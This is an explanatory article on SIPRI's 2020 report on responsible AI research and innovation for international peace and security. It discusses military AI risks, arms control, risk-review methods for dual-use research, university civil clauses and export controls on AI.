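# SIPRI's 2020 report on responsible AI research and innovation for international peace and security

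## The report and the risks it addresses

In November 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, a report of about 34 pages by Vincent Boulanin, Kolja Brockmann and Luke Richards. The report covers the danger that military use of artificial intelligence (AI) poses to peace and security, and what universities, research institutes and companies could do about it. The authors propose responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach in which the people who create a technology look for its likely harms early and adjust their work to prevent them. They ask how RRI could serve the goals of arms control, meaning the rules and measures by which states limit the development, spread or use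 of weapons and military technology.

Boulanin and Richards worked at SIPRI on emerging military technologies. Brockmann worked in its programme on the arms trade and on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Their proposal combines the two fields. It would build on existing AI ethics initiatives and on export controls, the laws that require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad.

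### The 2018 disarmament agenda

The report starts from a United Nations disarmament agenda that Secretary-General António Guterres announced on 24 May 2018 and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published as *Securing Our Common Future* (2018). Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda* sets out its three priorities: eliminating biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, reducing the harm from conventional weapons, and dealing with new military technologies before they cause harm.

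Responsible innovation belongs to the last of these. The full text of the United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2018) recalls the scientists who organised against nuclear weapons after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 appeal, and compares them with the engineers and entrepreneurs now speaking out about AI weapons. Guterres promises to "engage and work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation", so that science is used for peaceful purposes and knowledge spreads responsibly.

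The UN agenda makes this promise in one sentence, with no definition or method. Boulanin and colleagues interpret it broadly, as an approach that academia, the private sector and governments can use together to reduce the risks of new technologies. The promise mentions only scientists, engineers and industry, but governments have firmer duties elsewhere in the agenda. For instance, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The SIPRI report is best understood as an attempt to supply the method that the UN text lacks.

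A month after SIPRI's report came out, the disarmament campaign group Article 36 cautioned in *Envisioning Sustainable Security* (2020) that promoting responsible innovation "is no substitute for political action, laws and policies". In the SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues treat responsible research and innovation as a way to achieve arms control objectives, not as a substitute for such measures. They leave open how much this approach can do when states agree on little.

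### Humanitarian and strategic risks

The report divides the dangers of military AI into humanitarian risks and strategic risks. Humanitarian risks are risks of unlawful or avoidable harm to people in war. The standard example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The law of war requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions. The United Nations agenda said in 2018 that better technology might make some weapons more accurate and reduce collateral harm, but that machines were still far from reliably making the judgements the law requires. It also contrasted autonomous weapons with landmines and the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War, which worked without an operator but behaved simply enough to predict. An autonomous weapon may do things that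 nobody anticipated or can explain afterwards, and then it is unclear who should answer for any deaths it causes.

Strategic risks concern relations between states. Military AI may make arms races, escalation or war more likely. Decision-support software, which analyses intelligence and gives commanders recommendations, illustrates how AI could pose these risks without firing weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) argued that such systems make miscalculation and misperception between adversaries more likely, since software trained on data can give unpredictable outputs in situations unlike its training data. The foundation also calls machine learning "inherently unreliable", which is a stronger claim than this argument supports. But the argument is strongest for military crises between major powers, because there is very little data on them and errors would do the most harm.

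Nuclear forces are the extreme case. A SIPRI report on AI and nuclear risk, published in June 2020 with Boulanin as lead author, recommended that states be more open with one another about their AI programmes. Petr Topychkanov, a SIPRI researcher on nuclear disarmament, warned at the time against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing, and called the conversation "still new and speculative".

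The two categories classify consequences, so one machine can pose both kinds of risk. Decision-support software creates a humanitarian risk if it labels a hospital as a barracks, and a strategic risk if it labels a rival's military exercise as preparation for an attack. Reducing one kind of risk may not reduce the other. A drone that never hit a civilian would be a humanitarian improvement, but it could still set off an arms race or make a government more willing to start a war.

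### Development, diffusion and use

Boulanin and colleagues also distinguish three "risk vectors", or routes by which AI can threaten peace and security: its development, diffusion and use.

Development covers the choices that engineers make while building a system. For example, a vehicle-recognition model trained on pictures from one region in summer may fail in snow, and the engineers may not find out, because the inner workings of such models are hard to interpret. The report has a separate box on this "black box" problem. Strategic risk can also arise during development, before anyone fields a weapon, if one state's research programme leads a rival to believe that it has to race.

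Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, to new users. Software spreads unusually easily. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, and a new owner can adapt it to another purpose without repeating the original training. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre (2023) reported that openly available equivalents of OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months respectively. Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the message board 4chan. A developer may thus unintentionally give a capability to an army or an armed group.

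Even a well-built system can cause harm through the way its intended owner uses it. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of autonomous naval vessels operating close to another state's ships. If the other crew misread a vessel's behaviour, a peacetime encounter could escalate. The same article describes how an accident led to escalation in the Second World War. Germany and Britain both began the war avoiding attacks on each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

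### Does civilian AI reach the military?

The case for involving civilian researchers depends on the premise that AI made for civilian purposes ends up in military systems. Many institutions assume this. The United Nations (2018) wrote that innovation in military technology "generally originates in the private sector". SIPRI observed in 2026 that states and arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software and data for military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes defence contractors partnering with AI companies.

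Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, tested the premise that weapons makers draw on civilian AI and found almost no evidence for it. Patents cite earlier patents, so if weapons makers were drawing on civilian AI, some weapons patents should cite AI patents. The researchers used the Espacenet database to collect patents from EU member states dated between January 2008 and June 2018. One group, representing civilian AI, came from class G06N, which covers computing based on special models such as neural networks. The other came from F41 and F42, the classes for weapons and ammunition. The search returned 5,365 patents, of which 724 cited at least one other patent, for a total of 2,438 citations. Weapons patents made 1,890 of these citations and AI patents made 524, while the remaining 24 were of unknown origin. None of the citations linked the AI class with the weapons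 classes.

An arms company may file an invention under a civilian patent class, so Schmid and colleagues regrouped the German patents by company. They counted a firm as military if, for example, it appeared on SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms sellers or earned more than half its revenue from arms. The results hardly changed. Most AI citations were between civilian firms. In only one pair did one defence company cite another (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin), and in three pairs a civilian firm cited a defence firm, the opposite of the expected direction. Arms makers mostly cited themselves, with Rheinmetall doing so 231 times. A few defence companies held both AI and weapons patents, so the transfer this method could detect took place within single organisations.

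This evidence undercuts the idea that AI passes into weapons easily and automatically, as Schmid and colleagues say, but patents are a poor way to track software. An arms company can download an open model, hire a university's graduates or rent machine learning as a service without generating a patent citation. Schmid and colleagues list as limitations secret patents and trade secrets, their reliance on a single AI class, and the larger number of AI patents filed in Japan, the United States and China. Their data also stop in mid-2018, before the large general-purpose models whose copying and leaking Lamberth and Scharre describe.

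The other half of the study suggests where transfer may actually happen. Schmid and colleagues read 13 public documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both civilian and military business units. The institute produced AI knowledge for both purposes, but robustness and accuracy stood out in the military projects and explainability in the civilian ones. The researchers acknowledge that this sample cannot represent European research. They still conclude that assessments of dual-use risk should examine knowledge transfer among businesses and research bodies instead of patents. The SIPRI report wants to involve these same organisations.

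### Arms control and its limits for AI

Boulanin and colleagues present arms control as a process and as a tool for governing the development, diffusion and military use of AI. Existing agreements apply at different points. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the technology behind a weapon, while the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid making and stockpiling the weapon but do not restrict the underlying technology. New START capped how many weapons two states could hold, and other rules govern only how armies may use a weapon in war. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* adds confidence-building measures, such as notifying a rival in advance of an activity it might misread. The Canadian peace organisation gives arms control two aims, humanitarian protection and strategic stability, which match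 the two kinds of risk in the SIPRI report.

AI fits this tradition badly. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, since it has countless civilian uses and is developed mostly by private companies and research organisations. Governments cannot contain it as they tried to contain nuclear technology, and a great many parties would have to agree to any rule. "No AI" would be as vague a demand as "no industrialization" would have been in the nineteenth century. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a missile with forbidden software looks the same as one without it. Inspectors could examine the code, but a state could install a different version after they left, far more quickly than it could build another missile.

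Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless think that states could control some military uses of AI. They note that states have regulated poison gas, exploding bullets and submarines, with mixed results, without banning chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Success depended on whether states wanted the limit and whether it was clear and possible to check. States rarely wanted to limit weapons of high military value. The ban on blinding lasers has held, and it avoids technical thresholds by prohibiting lasers designed to blind.

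For AI, SIPRI's 2020 report suggests rules about things that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could tell from outside which ones carried nuclear warheads. Rules could also cover the visible conduct of autonomous ships, or access to the specialised chips needed to train large models. These options have gaps. An update can change a ship's behaviour overnight, chips matter much less once a trained model is in circulation, and no outside observer can see what part AI plays in nuclear command. The last gap is serious because it means that rules on some of the worst strategic risks would be among the hardest to verify. The report's case is strongest for weapons that can be recognised by their physical form and weak for decision-support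 software.

Of AI's applications, states have negotiated most directly on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 its 128 parties met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some governments had refused the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

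Campaigners called the result watered down. In Lamberth and Scharre's reading of history, states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, mostly according to whether they feared retaliation in kind, so the missing legal force may matter less than it seems. The delay is harder to excuse, because the same history suggests that weapons are easier to ban before armies come to rely on them, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots says that AI is already part of targeting on the battlefield. The convention also decides by consensus, so any one of the reluctant powers can block whatever text the two years produce.

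## How responsible research and innovation is meant to reduce the risks

Governments usually begin negotiating over a weapon when it exists or is clearly expected soon. Responsible research and innovation is meant to reduce risks earlier, while the technology is still a grant proposal or an unfinished program. It also depends on the people who build the technology, who can act before governments agree.

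### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for starting early rests on a problem that the academic David Collingridge described around 1980 and that is now named after him. *Emerging AI governance for international security* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." While a technology is young, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, businesses and users have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

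Stanley-Lockman, who studies military innovation, thinks that data science has already reached the late phase, when a technology is hard to change, because the knowledge has spread too widely for a few states to monitor it. If that is right, RRI comes too late for AI as a whole, but it may still be in time for a particular model or program, since each has its own early phase. For open software, that phase ends at release, because developers can redesign an unreleased program fairly easily but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

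### What the term means

René von Schomberg, a scholar of science policy, wrote a frequently cited definition of responsible research and innovation. He describes it as an open process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that both the work and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reproduces this definition and adds a more practical version, in which researchers identify the risks and benefits of their work, estimate how likely and how large these are, and use the results to limit or guide the design.

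Von Schomberg's version gives outsiders a say, whereas a team could carry out the three steps of the shorter version alone. Boulanin and his co-authors do ask for outside input, and they warn that a team looking for only one kind of risk will not automatically find the others. But the shorter version is easier to turn into a checklist, which can leave out that outside input.

### The advantages for arms control

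The third chapter of the 2020 SIPRI report presents RRI as a way of governing technology and sets out its advantages for arms control. It then covers the knowledge RRI requires in practice, the means of carrying it out and the possible outcomes.

RRI aims to prevent harm before anyone deploys the technology. In 2025 Boulanin and colleagues cited the 2020 report for the point that RRI also suits any technology and any type of risk. A treaty has to name what it restricts, so a ban on blinding lasers does not cover target-recognition software. RRI has no such limit, and researchers can use it where they are unsure whether existing law covers their work. Citing the SIPRI study, Stanley-Lockman adds that risk can arise at every stage of a technology's life, which gives people many chances to act. She calls early prevention a "partial antidote" to the problems of arms control.

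"Partial" seems right, particularly for strategic risks. A laboratory can make its software less useful to an armed group, but it has little influence over rivalry between states and may not know which choice is safer. Boulanin and colleagues describe this difficulty with open release. Publishing an advanced model could strengthen armies and malicious groups, but withholding it could lead states that feel left behind to respond with commercial or military measures. Both outcomes are plausible, and a review inside one university is poorly placed to choose between them.

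### Knowledge, means and outcomes

A sensible review needs people who understand both the software and how it could be misused. In workshops and interviews between 2022 and 2025, Boulanin and colleagues found that AI students and small companies often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with peace and security, which science and engineering courses rarely cover. Specialists can also miss things outside their field. AI researchers tend to stress what a new model adds to an attacker's abilities, while biosecurity experts point out that a biological weapon also requires money, skill and intent. When the SIPRI team asked experts how generative AI affected physical attacks, three called it game-changing, five said it mainly expanded existing threats, and three said it changed the character of those threats.

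Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, show how such a review could work. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin led the 2020 report. Their method borrows from ordinary risk management. Reviewers first ask what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Likelihood depends partly on the maturity of the work, since a tested software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper, and partly on how the researchers share it and with whom. To judge the consequences, reviewers consider who would suffer, whether the harm would be local or widespread, and whether the misuse would cause it directly or indirectly.

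The reviewers can then score likelihood and severity from one to three each and multiply the scores. Righetti and Boulanin give four possible responses:

- **Accept** the risk and release the work as planned.
- **Avoid** it, by pausing the work or not publishing.
- **Mitigate** it, by making misuse less likely or less harmful.
- **Transfer** it, by alerting colleagues, governments or others who can act.

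Many mitigation measures fall between full openness and secrecy. Researchers can leave dangerous details out of a paper, release a weaker version, publish in stages while they watch for misuse, or give access only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Expected benefits also matter, and Righetti and Boulanin consider indiscriminate closure "a very damaging response".

Responsible research and innovation takes staff and time. Many large universities and companies already have ethics boards and compliance teams, but the guidance they use is general, and few roboticists seem to know of it. Righetti and Boulanin want funders to require risk assessments, journals to review them, and supervisors to raise the subject with their students. They also contrast robotics with biology, where the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for biosecurity and health risks before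 posting them.

### An invented example: software that follows a moving object

Suppose a university group has written software that lets a small drone follow a moving object by camera. The group wants to track deer and plans to publish the code, which others could then use in weapons. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program, in drones that destroy themselves on impact, and that the Islamic State has used open drone software for attacks.

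| Stage | Who asks | Question | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal | Lead researcher and funder | Who besides biologists would want this? | The software recognises animals only, instead of following anything the user selects |
| Design | Students, supervisor and an outside drone specialist | Does it keep following if the pilot loses radio contact? | The drone stops and hovers when the link fails |
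| Before release | Ethics board and export-compliance staff | Who could download it, and how much work would misuse take? | The group publishes its paper but gives the working program only to identified users |
| After release | The people maintaining the code | Who is adapting it, and for what? | The group refuses support or updates and reports misuse |

The question about radio contact matters because jamming is a common defence against drones. If the software can follow a target by itself, an attack drone no longer needs its pilot for the last part of the flight.

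The group might rate misuse as highly likely (three) and its severity as medium (two), since each small drone can injure only a few people. Multiplying the two gives six, a high risk on Righetti and Boulanin's scale. A colleague who thought misuse only moderately likely would get four, a medium risk, so the score mostly reflects judgments that the group still has to debate.

Some of the changes are also weaker than they look, because anyone with the source code can delete the instruction to hover or retrain the software to recognise vehicles. Controlled access is harder to get around, but it makes the work harder for other scientists to check and reuse. Before choosing, the group should find out whether equally good tracking software is already free online. If it is, withholding this version would burden colleagues and stop hardly anyone.

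### Review before training in biology

The most detailed recent plan for early review concerns biological AI models, which developers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. A model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind better to human cells. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers of the riskiest models undergo a risk-benefit review before training begins. This would extend to software the kind of review that biosafety committees and funders already apply to laboratory work on dangerous pathogens.

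The review has five parts. The first, the trigger, determines which models need a review. Developers need one if they can reasonably expect the model to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting which mutations would let a virus evade immunity. They also need one if they plan to train the model on sensitive pathogen data, defined as the top four levels of a proposed five-level scale. Hanke and colleagues expect the trigger to apply to only a small fraction of models.

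Reviewers then assess risk and benefit separately. The risk score rises if the model would work across many pathogens, if the developers plan an open release, or if the model would surpass what is already freely available. For the benefit score, developers should name a near-term public health use, and reviewers ask whether a less dangerous method could achieve the same result. The fourth part combines the two scores. The fifth recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk and, as a last resort, not building the model.

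Leaving data out of a model's training set is a safeguard that takes little effort, but developers have to do it before training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out some viral sequences, which made the model worse at virus-related tasks while preserving its general abilities. Others can partly undo this safeguard by training an open model further on the missing data. Hanke and colleagues therefore suggest that developers also make conditional commitments in advance. For instance, a developer might agree to offer only controlled access if tests show that the model can predict viable new variants of viruses absent from its training data.

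This is still a proposal. It has no numerical thresholds, and Hanke and colleagues call for case studies to find out whether such reviews are workable and reduce risk.

### How much can researchers foresee?

Righetti and Boulanin accept the objection that researchers cannot predict distant uses of their work when it concerns fundamental research, which may have many applications that nobody can see yet. They think it is much less true of work close to practical use. For example, it is easy to see that camera-based navigation could guide a drone strike.

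Hanke and colleagues make a similar distinction between specialised and general-purpose models. Developers built EVEScape, for example, to predict viral mutations that escape immunity, so they knew its main capability from the start, whereas general-purpose models acquire abilities that nobody planned. Even for specialised models, experts may disagree about what counts as "reasonably anticipated". This is one reason for the second trigger, because whether a dataset contains sensitive sequences is less a matter of opinion.

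This reply works for the deer-tracking software and for many biological models, but less well for large general-purpose models, which matter a great deal here. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and the Chinese military have used Meta's Llama models. A review at the planning stage could hardly have listed all the ways an army might use a language model. Developers of such models have to rely more on tests after training, and they have to run those tests before release if they plan to publish the model.

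### Does voluntary review change anything?

Researchers may foresee a harm and carry on anyway. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse, though most of the models pose no substantial risk and need no safeguard. The incentives to raise concerns are also weak. An academic who flags a project for review may lose time or funding, and a company may put a product launch ahead of a review. Small companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

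The two 2026 papers propose different responses to this problem. Righetti and Boulanin want a change in research culture more than new regulation, and suggest both awards for good risk assessments and conditions on grants. Hanke and colleagues would also begin with voluntary review but, if it proves useful and workable, would make it compulsory for models that could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic. They see funding as a good point of control because funders can ask for a review before paying.

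The second plan is more convincing because it does not rely on self-reporting alone. Hanke and colleagues expect lead researchers at universities to flag their own models and concede that some may not, but a funder could still catch a risky model when assessing the grant application. However, they warn that slow or inconsistent compulsory reviews could push work to places with weaker oversight. A funder's conditions also do not bind a company that pays for its own research. SIPRI researchers concluded in 2025 that self-governance would not be enough.

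### Civil clauses

Some academics would prefer a fixed rule to case-by-case judgement, such as a civil clause, which commits a university or research institute to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the German tradition to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, after scientists had served the Nazi war effort. The Science Council of Japan pledged in 1950 never to take part in research for war, and reaffirmed the pledge in 2017 after the defence ministry began to fund university projects. The 1954 convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also rules out work for military requirements.

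Such a rule has advantages over RRI because it requires no forecast and prevents a researcher from justifying a weapons contract by arguing that it scores only four out of nine. Altmann and colleagues also argue that civilian science keeps results open to everyone and allows rival countries to cooperate.

But governments and universities are now reconsidering these commitments. In 2024, the European Commission and the German research ministry both called for closer links between civilian and military research. dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reports that the senate of the University of Kassel voted on 4 November 2026 to change its clause. In a student ballot, 82% had voted to keep it. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reports that the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats in Bremen want to abolish the state's clause, as does the Green senator who began the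 effort to put it into law.

Some supporters of the change in Kassel argued that nobody can clearly separate civilian from military research anymore. Stefan Stache, a union representative in the university senate, responded in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from employees defending the clause. He said that armies have always been able to use civilian goods, but that the purpose of the research is what counts, and people can still tell civilian from military purposes.

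That is a fair defence of the clause, but a civil clause governs what a university sets out to do, while RRI also considers what others may do with the results. The deer-tracking software has a civilian purpose, so it would comply with the clause, and the group could publish it for any army or militia to download. A university could sensibly have both a civil clause and RRI. The Kassel employees wanted more than a sentence in their university's constitution. In Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, they called for an elected ethics commission, independent of the university's leadership, whose decisions would be binding.

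## The two existing systems the report builds on: AI ethics initiatives and export controls

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues suggested that arms control specialists could reach academia and companies through two existing systems. One is made up of responsible-AI initiatives, which include the principles, standards, bodies and company practices that aim to make AI ethical and safe. The other is made up of export controls and the procedures organisations use to comply with them.

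SIPRI researchers had already proposed stronger self-governance and compliance standards for the private sector in *BIO PLUS X*, a report on new technologies and biological weapons, according to WorldECR's *Self-governance and compliance could reduce emerging tech risk*.

Responsible-AI initiatives can address any kind of harm but are seldom binding. Export controls are legally binding but apply only when certain items are sent abroad. Combining the two makes sense if each can make up for what the other lacks.

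### Responsible-AI initiatives

The report's fourth chapter lists notable AI ethics initiatives and charts the principles they often cite. Two typical documents from that time are the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in 2019, and a 2020 standard from the engineering association IEEE for assessing how autonomous systems affect human well-being.

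"Responsible AI" has no agreed definition. In 2025 Boulanin and colleagues summarised it in six principles: a system should be safe (it works as intended and its failures do limited damage), secure (it resists attack and misuse), legal, ethical, trustworthy (its outputs are accurate and predictable), and socially desirable and sustainable.

An engineer who follows these principles, for instance by testing how a vision system performs in fog, will often reduce humanitarian risk as well. The principles are less suited to strategic risk, because even an accurate and lawful weapon can set off an arms race.

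For a long time, people working on responsible AI concentrated on social harms such as discriminatory algorithms and lost jobs. Many thought that only military AI affected international security, and computer scientists had little tradition of considering dual-use problems. In 2020, arms control specialists could therefore find an audience and a vocabulary in responsible AI initiatives, but little work on war.

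### Company practice by 2025

That changed within five years. By 2025 twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe the risks of their models and how the companies respond to those risks. They included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. All twelve prioritised the risk of misuse, whether for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the change to generative AI, fears about the many elections of 2024, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. More interest in security did not always mean more caution, as OpenAI, Google and Meta became willing to take military contracts over the same period.

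Companies mainly test their models in two ways. In benchmarking, they ask a model a fixed set of questions, for example about how to make a biological weapon. Benchmarks are easy to automate and their results are easy to compare, but the results mislead if the answers were in the model's training data. In red-teaming, experts or other AI systems try to get harmful output from the model. Red teams are more flexible, but they cannot anticipate every misuse. OpenAI had tested its early language models for malware and misleading political content, but then found people using them to advertise a dubious medical product and to act out racist fantasies.

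After testing, developers add safeguards. They filter a model's inputs and outputs, check users' identities, watch for suspicious use and cut off customers who break the rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged robots, developed a way to detect when someone has armed one or is firing a weapon from it.

Outsiders can check little of this. Companies told the SIPRI team that publishing details of their tests would help people evade the safeguards, and that they preferred to share them with government institutes and with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The concern is reasonable, but without those details the public can't tell whether a framework has ever changed a decision. Companies can also weaken their commitments quickly. The release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to rush out their own products, and in 2025 Meta and YouTube loosened some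 of their restrictions.

### Small firms and universities

Small and medium-sized firms, which make up most of Europe's AI industry, typically have few or no people to test their models, whereas a large American company can hire chemists and biologists to do it. In a discussion with Boulanin and colleagues, representatives of these smaller firms asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers.

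Review boards at large universities can advise on misuse, ethics and export law, but researchers usually have to approach them first. Junior researchers in particular often publish without consulting them, sometimes despite a duty to do so. For example, a roboticist might put an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones on the code-sharing site GitHub, where any army could download it. Universities seldom reward caution in promotion decisions. Only a few, including New York University and Delft University of Technology, have worked to bring ethics and responsible innovation into technical teaching.

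Export-control staff already do some of what these organisations lack. They screen recipients, and the law requires researchers to take their questions seriously.

### How export controls work

According to SIPRI, four groups of supplier states agree on common export control standards and lists of controlled goods, software and technology. They are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (founded in 1975), the Australia Group (1985), which covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996). The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, and is the most relevant to AI. National authorities apply the lists and decide on licences.

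Kolja Brockmann, one of the three authors of the 2020 report, described for SIPRI in 2026 how these rules apply to AI. An exporter has to work through several questions:

1. **Does a list cover the item?** Most entries give technical specifications, and an item that falls short of them is not on the list.
2. **If the item is software or know-how, how closely does it relate to something on the list?** Software may need a licence if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology, meaning specific information such as plans, formulas or models, needs one only if it is "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the list.
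3. **Does an exemption apply?** Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt.
4. **Does a catch-all control apply?** Unlisted software or technology still needs a licence if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo.

If the answers point to control, the exporter applies for a licence. A decision can take anything from days to months.

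The word "required" has a narrow meaning here. If a list covers a navigation sensor only above a certain accuracy, a calibration method that lifts the sensor above that threshold is "required". A textbook on sensors is not, even though it would help an engineer build one.

The exemptions are also narrower than they sound. The European Union defines basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective" (quoted in Héau 2025, *The EU Research Security Initiative*), which excludes much of engineering. Information is in the public domain if people can pass it on without restriction.

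Under export controls, emailing a file abroad can count as an export, and so can training someone or explaining a method in a meeting. Lawyers call this intangible technology transfer. EU rules on technical assistance even cover help given to a visiting researcher from outside the EU.

### Why open publication can fall outside control

The group with the deer-tracking software from the earlier example could share its program in several ways, with different legal results.

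| What the group does | Does it need a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the code openly | Probably not | The program has many uses, and public software is generally exempt |
| Emails unreleased code to a partner abroad | Probably not, but it has to check | The code is not public yet, so the answer depends on the lists |
| Sends the code to an army laboratory in a country under a UN arms embargo | Yes | The catch-all control covers unlisted software for military use there |
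| Adapts the program to guide a foreign company's missile | Probably | The group has now modified the software for a listed weapon |

The researchers could not rely on the exemption for basic research, because tracking deer is a practical aim, but they would hardly need it. A catch-all control depends on where the software is going and how it will be used, and someone who posts code on a public website has no particular recipient in mind. An armed group could download the program the next day, and the researchers would not have broken any export rule.

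Export controls can make the less careful choice simpler, and a busy researcher could reasonably decide to upload everything rather than give the program only to users the group has checked. Code shared only with checked users stays non-public, so each transfer abroad may need a legal check. Stony Brook University's *Drones (UAS) in Research* tells staff to contact the research security office before sharing "non-public drone software" with foreign persons. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Use of Drones and Export Control Compliance* likewise applies to non-public data and proprietary flight-control software, and warns that a licence from the US Department of Commerce may take 60 days or more.

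The public-domain exemption does not clearly cover publishing controlled technology for the first time. The EU's wording covers information that someone "has" already made available, so a researcher should ask before uploading unpublished controlled technology.

### What compliance staff could add

An internal compliance programme is the staff, procedures and training an organisation uses to make sure it obeys export controls. Its staff help classify each item, check who will receive it and ask how it will be used. A responsible research and innovation (RRI) review needs much the same information before release, and compliance staff can insist on getting it.

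Export controls also have a link to arms control that most AI ethics initiatives lacked. They help carry out non-proliferation treaties, UN Security Council resolutions and parts of humanitarian and human rights law, a role for which Héau cites the 2020 report. A university with a compliance officer therefore already employs someone whose job exists partly because of arms control.

More universities have set up compliance programmes for research since the EU published guidance on them in 2021, but Héau finds that awareness is very uneven. Universities and institutes in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden appear the most active. AI researchers probably know less about export rules than about security risks in general, which they already know little about. Compliance offices are short of money and staff. A central office can keep procedures consistent, but it needs researchers to help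 classify the technology because they know it best.

EU countries also disagree on whether and how export controls apply to technology stored in the cloud. International contacts are too common for anyone to review them all closely. In 2021, 70% of Swedish scientific publications had a co-author abroad. Some academics see the controls as a threat to their freedom, although the German licensing authority says the aim is "solely to prevent its misuse".

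A more basic problem is that compliance staff assess only what the law requires. They could correctly tell the deer-tracking group that it needs no licence, and the group might take this as approval to publish. Export law also doesn't cover sales to a country's own army, even though these can contribute to an arms race. Compliance procedures would help RRI only if somebody also considered harm after the legal check.

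### Algorithms, training data and models

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann shows which parts of an AI system export controls can cover. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they rarely count as "required" for a listed item. The purpose of training data becomes clearer as people select and label it. A large set of holiday photographs could be used to train almost any vision system, but thousands of infrared images of tanks, labelled by type, suggest a military one. The same reasoning applies to the trained model.

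Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a special dataset, which makes the software's purpose easier to establish. General-purpose models are much harder to control. A company may sell one as an ordinary product and a customer may then build it into a weapon, but licensing every transfer would seriously disrupt research and trade. Export controls therefore work best on software made for a military purpose and worst on the general civilian AI that the 2020 report hoped to bring under better governance.

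Enforcement is difficult even where the rules are clear. Customs officers cannot see a file leave the country, so authorities rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. *The Militarization of Technology* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) describes a widening range of companies and research institutes that take part in producing military and security equipment, so the number of researchers who export unknowingly is likely to grow.

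Governments also lack a shared view of which AI exports to refuse. Treaties make it fairly clear what to refuse for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For conventional weapons, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires members to consider whether an export could contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. But no agreement specifies which military uses of AI are too dangerous to supply technology for, despite years of debate about autonomous weapons and about systems such as Lavender, which Israel has used to select targets.

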